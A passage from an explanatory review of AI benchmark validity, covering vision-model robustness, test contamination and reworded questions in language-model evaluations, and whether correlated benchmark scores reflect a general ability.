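| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| A random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. In the control (second row), restoring renditions recovered the lost accuracy without increasing the total number of pictures. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, which suggests that adding more photographs would not fix the problem, although commercial training sets are far larger than either.

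If anything, 17.8% may be too high. About 98% of the images the classifier selected were photographs, so roughly a million other pictures could have been included by mistake. Some real transfer probably still remains, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP's success with drawings depended mostly on having drawings in its training data, but not necessarily drawings of the same things. A model that recognises a sketched dog after training on sketched cats and photographed dogs is still generalising, but less than one that recognises a sketch after training on no sketches at all.

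The photographs-only model also kept its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, so removing renditions did not make it generally fragile. It may also do well on those tests because its training data included similar photographs, such as ones taken from odd angles. The experiment did not test this, because it did not remove such photographs.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

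For years, the standard test of robustness to corrupted images was ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise, weather effects and digital damage. The web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures, so a model trained on web data has already been trained on similar distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed a replacement, LAION-C, with six artificial distortions that should be rare even in web data. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, and the model must choose among 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "boat".

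They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. In each of the 11,400 human trials, a person looked at a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. They also further trained one large web-trained model on the distortions, to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Accuracy before and after training on the distortions | Best model against best person |
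|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilt from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% → 80.6% | Similar |
| Vertical lines | Redrawn as bent line segments | 51.2% → 93.6% | Similar, but people led at the strongest level |
| Glitched | Strips and colours shifted | 69.8% → 96.8% | Similar |
| Geometric shapes | Covered with overlapping shapes | 64.4% → 89.8% | Model far ahead |
| Stickers | Covered with patches of other images | 24.6% → 67.4% | Model far ahead |
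| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares made lighter or darker | 88.2% → 97.8% | Model far ahead |

A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on distorted pictures. The comparison is between the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people in each condition, so it is weak evidence about a typical model, but it does show that some models can handle very strange images.

Models seem to recognise pictures differently from people. Li and colleagues measured whether models and people made mistakes on the same pictures. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They think the models use many cues, probably including the background. If so, a model could beat people at naming a bird hidden under stickers and still fail when the bird appears somewhere unusual.

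It is harder to establish how unfamiliar the distortions are. Part of the evidence is that models do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but a test can be hard simply because it hides most of the object. Better evidence comes from a standard measure of the distance between image collections, by which LAION-C is about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C is about 40. Searches of LAION also easily turned up images with ImageNet-C's kinds of damage.

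### What counts as out-of-distribution?

"Out-of-distribution" has a reasonably clear meaning for an ImageNet model, because anyone can inspect the training pictures and see that few of them are drawings. A web collection has no such boundary. It changes with every new crawl, so test pictures unlike those in one model's training data may resemble pictures in its successor's. Guaranteeing that the test pictures are new doesn't fully solve this problem. ObjectNet's pictures did not exist when OpenAI collected CLIP's training data, but that data could have included similar pictures.

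Outsiders cannot check training data that the developer does not disclose. This problem affects most leading vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Language models have a similar problem with test questions that leak into their training data.

*OODBench*, a benchmark for vision-language models by Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), redefines "out-of-distribution". The term usually refers to categories absent from training, but the researchers argue that this definition no longer works because nobody can list the categories in open-ended web data. They instead count an object as out-of-distribution if models have probably learned little about it in that kind of picture. The object may be incidental to the scene or have an unusual form, even if its category is common.

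To build the benchmark, Lin and colleagues used several CLIP-like models to score how well each object's name matched the picture. They made "hard" items from objects that all the models scored as weak matches, and "simple" items from objects that only some did. People then checked the results. The final benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, and Lin and colleagues report that ten leading vision-language models did notably worse on them than on ordinary items.

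The drop is useful to know about, especially for a driving system that must notice an object at the edge of a scene. It is weaker evidence about how models handle unfamiliar data, because the selection favours items that are difficult for CLIP-like models, and many vision-language models may share their weaknesses. If "out-of-distribution" means "what such models recognise poorly", it is nearly true by definition that models do poorly out-of-distribution. The paper also reports a separate check, which found negligible overlap in meaning between the items and the training data of open-source models. Nobody outside the companies can run that check on closed models.

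Crabbé and colleagues suggest that a model's internal workings might help in judging its robustness when its training data are secret. In most of the robust CLIP models they examined, a few of the numbers representing an image were far larger than the rest. None of the non-robust models had this pattern. However, its absence is not a reliable sign of fragility, because it also disappeared from CLIP models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and most of these stayed more robust than ordinary ImageNet models.

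### Wide coverage as a way to be robust

Broad training data is still useful in practice. A museum that wants to search its collection of drawings needs a model that recognises drawings, whether or not the model had to generalise to do so. In the 2024 experiment, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The special training methods in DomainBed produced no comparable gain. Fang and colleagues concluded that researchers who want robust models should pay more attention to designing datasets.

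The LAION-C results suggest that some modern models also handle distortions that were probably not in their training data, so coverage and generalisation should not always be treated as competing explanations for robustness.

Coverage helps only if the training data includes the change, either because someone anticipated it or because the web happened to contain it. CLIP reads printed text in images well, but it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy dataset on which a simple classifier working directly on the pixels does better. When CLIP's creators searched its 400 million training pictures, they found almost none that resembled MNIST digits. They called the hope that a large enough dataset would make everything familiar "a naive assumption".

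Small changes can also reduce accuracy. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, adapted CLIP models to new tasks, and the models sometimes reached near-perfect accuracy on unshifted images. A mild shift of a kind rare in CLIP's original training could still hurt them disproportionately, compared with models trained from scratch. Further training on examples of the shift made them much more robust, so an organisation that knows what its own images will look like can supply the missing examples itself.

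## Do language models keep their scores when questions are reworded or new?

If a language model's training data contain a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, the model's score on that benchmark is a poor predictor of how well it would do on similar new questions. Researchers call this problem *contamination*.

Developers commonly search their training data for long runs of words that match a benchmark, and delete what they find. This can miss a question that somebody has paraphrased, and outsiders cannot search data that a company keeps secret. They can still test the finished model, in three main ways:

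- **Reword or renumber known questions.** The solution keeps the same steps, so a lower score may mean that the model depended on the exact original.
- **Write new questions to the old recipe.** This checks whether the score holds for similar questions in general, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet. The new questions must be as hard as the old ones.
- **Use questions published after training ended.** The model cannot have memorised these, although it may have trained on similar older ones.

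The last method can help distinguish contamination from a change in difficulty if the questions are dated, as they are in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Suppose one model's training data end in March and another's in September. If the questions from after March are harder, both models should do worse on them. If only the first model's score falls in March and the second's holds up until September, contamination is the likelier cause. Questions that are new to one model may not be new to later ones. The 2025 AIME was new to models trained before that February, but a model trained later could have learned from published solutions.

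### What a lower score can mean

In a paired comparison, a model answers an original question and an altered version of it. The questions in this table are invented.

| Version | Question | Official answer | If the model fails only this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A box holds 6 pens. Ana buys 4 boxes and gives away 5 pens. How many pens does she have left? | 19 | |
| New numbers | The same, with 7 pens in a box, 3 boxes and 4 pens given away | 17 | It may have memorised the original |
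| Larger numbers | The same, with 48 pens in a box, 37 boxes and 689 pens given away | 1,087 | The arithmetic may be too hard for it |
| Extra clause | The original, plus "3 of the pens have dried up" | 19 | The question may be flawed, since one could reasonably leave out the dried-up pens |

One pair cannot show which explanation is right, and a score can also drop by chance. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs. It gets both versions right in 78 pairs, both wrong in 5, only the original right in 12 and only the altered version right in 5. Its score falls from 90% on the originals to 83% on the altered versions.

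The 83 pairs with matching results do not affect the difference in scores. If the alteration had no effect, each of the other 17 pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14% of the time. The same seven-point drop could also come from seven pairs that all favoured the original. That would be much stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, but a reader who sees only the two scores cannot tell which case occurred.

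### New questions in an old style

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains more than 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether those scores would hold on GSM1k, their new set of problems of the same kind.

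People wrote all the problems, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps. Other workers then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

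Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways that the new problems were no harder:

- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 on the old set and 4.36 on the new one.
- Two older models, whose training data came from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets. Both were weak at arithmetic, so this check adds little.

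The models whose scores fell most lost about 8 percentage points on the new problems. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about as well or only slightly worse. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

To look for memorisation, the team measured how readily each model would generate the text of the GSM8K test:

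(1/c) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each piece of text x_i given the pieces before it, and c is the number of characters. Models with a higher value tended to have a larger drop, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36 and some models did not fit the pattern. Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet the Llemma models lost almost nothing on GSM1k. Another model had one of the largest drops but a fairly low value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also overfit a benchmark without training on it, by collecting similar training data or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best.

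The strongest models may have kept their scores because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for the company to have filtered the data for that model alone.

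### New names and numbers

Writing over a thousand good problems by hand is expensive. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. It tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. It also added harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant clause. The table gives accuracy (%) for six of the models.

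| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models had a lower average score. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as support for the view that language models match patterns from their training data and cannot do "genuine logical reasoning".

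The renumbering results are weak support for such a broad conclusion. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), an ICLR Blogposts article, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out that a score on 100 questions is uncertain. For a model with 88% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 3.2 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors. In their own significance test, Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original questions as exact. In a later version of their paper, they accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions but do not think more statistical testing would add much.

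The new numbers could also be harder. In the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed in full, the original question has 62 toys, while the altered versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in addition, and estimated how much the larger numbers would lower their scores on this template. The estimate was 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini, which is most of its actual drop, and 0.8 points for Llama3-8b-instruct. This is only one of 100 templates, and the others may not have the same problem.

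Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, examined all of them. They ran 20 of the open models again and fitted a statistical model to each one's answers:

logit P(correct) = a + b × V + u_t

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one, and u_t allows each template t to have its own difficulty. A negative b means that the altered versions are harder for the model. Only 8 of the 20 models had a b significantly different from zero. Długosz and colleagues then added a measure of how large a question's numbers are, the sum of their base-10 logarithms. For the invented pen questions, this is 2.1 for the original and 6.1 for the version with larger numbers. The altered questions had larger numbers overall, and once they accounted for this, b was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

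A non-significant result does not prove that there was no drop, especially with only 100 original questions. Scores fell for 22 of the 25 models, but this is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because all the models took the same altered questions, and larger numbers in those questions could have lowered every score. Some small models from 2024 probably did rely on memorised questions, but renumbering made almost no difference to GPT-4o's score.

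### Clauses that should not matter

Adding an irrelevant clause to the questions lowered scores much more, and by too much to be chance variation from a small set of questions. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, because the smaller ones still count, but two models subtracted them and answered 185.

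That is a clear mistake, but many clauses of this kind are ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant, and kept 117 questions. On those, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was indistinguishable from no loss.

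In one rejected clause, some basketball shots first counted as three-pointers were later confirmed as two-pointers. That could well change the total, so a model that adjusts its answer has read the question sensibly.

The filtering has weaknesses. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions and a second AI judge kept 36%, and the two often disagreed, though the drops were insignificant with either judge. An AI judge might also call a clause ambiguous precisely when it tends to mislead AI models, which would remove the questions that best expose the fault. Human judges would have made the result more convincing.

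The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe leading models. But GPT-4o was in the original study and its drop disappeared too, which points more to a flaw in the questions than to progress since 2024. The strongest models now seem to have little trouble with school arithmetic when the numbers change or a clearly irrelevant clause is added. This narrow result does not show how they perform when a change to the question also changes how to solve it.

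### Changes that call for a different answer

*Counterfactual tasks* keep a familiar skill but change one of the usual rules. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, the same digits add up to 100. A model that has learned how carrying works should get both right, while one that has only learned many sums in base 10 will tend to answer 89.

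Wu and colleagues tried this approach in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), they tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. Accuracy was consistently lower under the unusual rules, but mostly still above chance. A separate check tested whether the models had understood the changed rule. GPT-4 usually passed, so misunderstanding was not the main reason for its lower scores.

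The drop shows that a model's skill is not fully general and depends partly on practice under the usual rules, which matters for claims of transfer. But the results do not fit pure recitation, and the drop does not prove that the model has memorised particular answers. People who learned to add in base 10 would also be slower and less accurate in base 9. The models tested are several generations old.

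*MATH-Perturb* (2025) applies a similar idea to competition mathematics. It takes the hardest problems in an older benchmark, MATH, and changes each in two ways. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) explains that the original solution method still works after the simple change but fails after the hard one. Both versions stay close to the original wording.

An invented example shows the difference between a simple change and a hard one. A standard inequality gives 2 as the smallest value of x + 1/x for positive x. Replacing 1/x with 4/x is a simple change because the same inequality gives the new answer, 4. Requiring x to be at least 2 is a hard change. The inequality still gives 2, but x + 1/x reaches 2 only at x = 1, which is no longer allowed, so the correct answer is 2.5.

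A model can score lower on a hard version because the problem is harder, so its wrong answers are more informative than the drop in its score. A model that answers 2 has probably applied the familiar method without checking whether it still works, while one that answers 3 has made some other mistake.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers", which became the correct choice. A model that had learned to associate certain symptoms with a diagnosis could no longer pick that diagnosis from the list, and models lost accuracy. However, the new version also tests whether the model can reject every remaining option. Medical exams often ask for the best of several reasonable treatments, and when the best is removed, the second best may be defensible. A doctor therefore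 has to check that each altered question still has only one defensible answer.

### Solving a question once and solving it every time

An average score can also hide inconsistency. If a model gets 97% of easy questions right, it might always fail the same 3%, or it might occasionally fail any of them. Someone who runs the same task thousands of times without supervision needs to know which is the case.

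Two measures separate these cases. *Pass@k* counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, and *pass^k* counts it only if all k are right. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.97 and four attempts, pass@4 is almost 100% and pass^4 is about 89%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used the stricter measure on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Google DeepMind released the exam in November 2026. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer every version correctly in every run.

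None of the 18 models passed every family. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and could solve every family when given four attempts, but under the strict rule they passed an average of 85.8% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

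The top models' errors must have clustered in certain question families. Each family had four versions, each run four times, and a model passed only if all 16 answers were right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass about 61% of families (0.97^16), but the top models passed far more. Many of their errors involved images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, and more reasoning time helped much less there than with text.

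The exam is harder than a random sample of easy questions because of how Kelly and colleagues chose its questions, so it does not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four attempts, and they preferred questions on which a failure would look absurd. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which may have slightly favoured OpenAI's models.

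Even so, the results are strong evidence that leading models of late 2026 can have an ability without using it every time, which single-attempt scores near 100% would not have shown.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Memorised answers and flawed questions can also damage the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a fault and the project's code, and writes a repair, which hidden tests then check. Passing these tests doesn't necessarily mean that the project's maintainers would accept the repair. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after experienced engineers had reviewed the problems, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

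OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for extra features that the model had no reason to add.

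The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could solve these problems without inside knowledge, and all the other problems were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would have meant little.

Some models solved benchmark problems using information that was not in the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from a later version of the software.

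OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's reference number. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have revealed some of them, so OpenAI used another AI judge to check for leaks and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. The examples are convincing evidence of contamination, but they do not show how much it raised any model's score.

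The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer and milder signs of contamination under the same questioning. OpenAI also called for more tests that their authors keep private.

Private questions are harder to memorise, but using them can require trusting the companies whose models are being tested. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies' servers and rely on the companies not to train on them. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of a possible remedy, which runs tests on private benchmarks in cryptographically secure environments (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

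## Do correlated benchmark scores show a general ability?

New and reworded questions test a claim about one benchmark at a time, but claims of general ability usually draw on many benchmarks. If the models that do well in mathematics also do well in programming and science, one underlying ability may explain all their scores. The psychologist Charles Spearman made the same inference about people in 1904. He found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones, and proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, to explain the pattern.

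AI benchmark scores rise together too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks in pairs, calculating the rank correlation between the scores of models tested on both. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for two from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a programming benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are rough.

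### Reducing many scores to one

Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses a table of scores. It first puts every benchmark on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the total variance is

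(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

In principal component analysis (PCA), the first component explains 77% of the variance in five benchmarks' standardised scores if every pair correlates at r = 0.71, and 20% if the benchmarks are uncorrelated. Factor analysis, a closely related method, excludes the variation specific to each benchmark and analyses only the variation they share.

Studies of AI models usually find a very large first component. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in tests of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% for 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 12 benchmarks. The last two figures are not independent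 of each other, because both use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Krakauer explains that psychologists distinguish between g as a statistical summary of test scores and g as a cause of them. The summary is uncontroversial, but a large first component does not show that a single ability produced the correlations between scores, just as a cost-of-living index summarises thousands of prices without causing them.

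### The Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA needs a score for every model on every benchmark, and most real tables have large gaps. *Item response theory*, a method from educational and psychological testing, can work around them by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to whole benchmarks, and their method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula is

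predicted score = σ(α × (C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α controls how quickly the score rises with capability.

Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, GPT-4's predicted score would be σ(3 × −0.40), or 23%, and GPT-5's would be σ(3 × 0.65), or 88%.

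The team had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes to reproduce those scores as closely as possible. They can compare two models with no benchmark in common through other models tested on both sets of benchmarks, which is why they describe the method as "stitching" benchmarks together.

The units are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. Epoch AI instead scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model to estimate its uncertainty better.

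A single capability number for each model summarises the scores well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. Capability also predicted a different measure, the length of task a model can complete (in human working time), with an R² of 0.85. Individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison had a median R² of 0.62.

None of this tests whether there is a single ability, because the formula assumes one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false and say they chose it for simplicity.

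### "Claudiness" and what one number misses

When Epoch AI ran a PCA on the data behind the index, the first component accounted for about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes a second, much smaller component that was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at operating computers and carrying out office tasks but poorly at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

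Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still had an advantage in software engineering, but that their disadvantage in mathematics might be narrowing.

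Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want all-round models. Scores would rise together in either world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

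To measure how much information a single number leaves out, Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from scores on the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in models left out of the fitting. Using three factors raised this to 81%. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better than the three factors, although those methods fitted the data less well overall. The four benchmarks also failed Zhu's preset test for a separate "economic" factor. A buyer would therefore get most of the information in these scores from the average, and a little more from the individual results.

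### Newer models are better at everything

Scores can correlate strongly even if the abilities behind them are unrelated among models of the same age. Each cell in this invented example gives a model's programming score, then its mathematics score.

| Year | Weak at both | Better at mathematics | Better at programming | Strong at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
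| 2024 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2025 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

Within any one year, the correlation between programming and mathematics is exactly zero. Across all 12 models it is 0.73, and the first component accounts for 86% of the variance. In general, if both scores improve by the same amount each year and are unrelated within each year, the correlation is

r = B / (B + W)

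where B is the variance of the yearly averages (267 here) and W is the variance within a year (100). The wider the range of years, the larger B becomes and the closer r gets to 1.

Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. One of its measures, METR's time horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

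Researchers can estimate the trend and remove it. Krakauer and Zhu predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed what was left over. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) did the same for 19 difficult language tasks, but predicted scores from the number of parameters, a measure of model size.

| Study | Trend removed | Measure | Before | After |
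|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Much of the correlation remained, unlike in the toy example, where removing the trend would leave none. The size of the reduction is less certain, as Zhu's 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The adjustment is also crude, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, which could itself make their scores correlate across benchmarks. But Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes some real progress.

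Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers build specialised reasoning models. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend.

Even a correlation that remained after every adjustment would not show that improving one ability improves another. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but teaching a child new words does not make the child taller. Similarly, a developer may train a new model on better mathematics data and better programming data, which could raise both scores even if neither kind of data improves the other ability. Testing whether either kind improves both abilities requires an experiment that changes the training.

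### How many abilities are there?

Earlier studies have found different numbers of factors. According to Zhu's review, one found a general factor across 591 models, another found three factors among 29 models, and a third found eight among 60. The number depends partly on the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors.

Whether one factor dominates can also depend on how researchers convert the scores. An ordinary factor analysis gave Kearns one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then built a statistical model that adjusted for model size and assumed an S-shaped relation between ability and score. It produced two large factors, with 41% and 36%. Kearns credits this statistical model with removing a factor that mostly reflected size, but the S-shaped relation alone produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%. Converting the scores therefore seems to have mattered more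 than adjusting for size. On Zhu's data, a similar conversion made the first factor larger.

The ADeLe Team's more basic objection is that PCA and factor analysis detect only differences between models, so an ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, will not appear as a factor. The factors can therefore change with each new generation of models. Human populations are much more stable, and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests for them.

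ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) starts with the questions instead. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. Experts define 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as reasoning, attention or knowledge of a particular science, with a scale for each from 0 to above 5.
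2. Each question receives a level on every scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the size of the first collection as 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. For each model, the researchers plot the success rate against the level of each demand. The curve shows how much of that demand the model can handle.
4. A statistical model combines the levels to predict whether the AI model will answer a new question correctly.

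The team tested the predictions on 15 models, using kinds of task left out of the fitting. For a pair of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

That is useful evidence of transfer to new tasks, and the scales stay the same when new models appear. But the experts chose the 18 demands in advance, so good predictions do not show that models have 18 separate abilities. All 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the ADeLe Team accepts that much stronger models have since appeared.

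Including people in the comparison makes a single scale harder to defend. Most people find some abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both. A 2026 extension of the Epoch index therefore uses four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. The data filled only 6% of the table of scores, and the calculation produced a single set of axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. The four axes are a plausible description of the scores, but other divisions might fit just as well.

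### Giving every model the same preparation

Benchmarks may rank models differently partly because developers train for different things. A weaker model can beat a stronger one on a test if its training included more of that kind of question. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same extra training before each test.

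They used 61 openly available models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that came with training questions. They first tested the models as they were. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 tuned models, and tested each one on the same benchmark's test questions.

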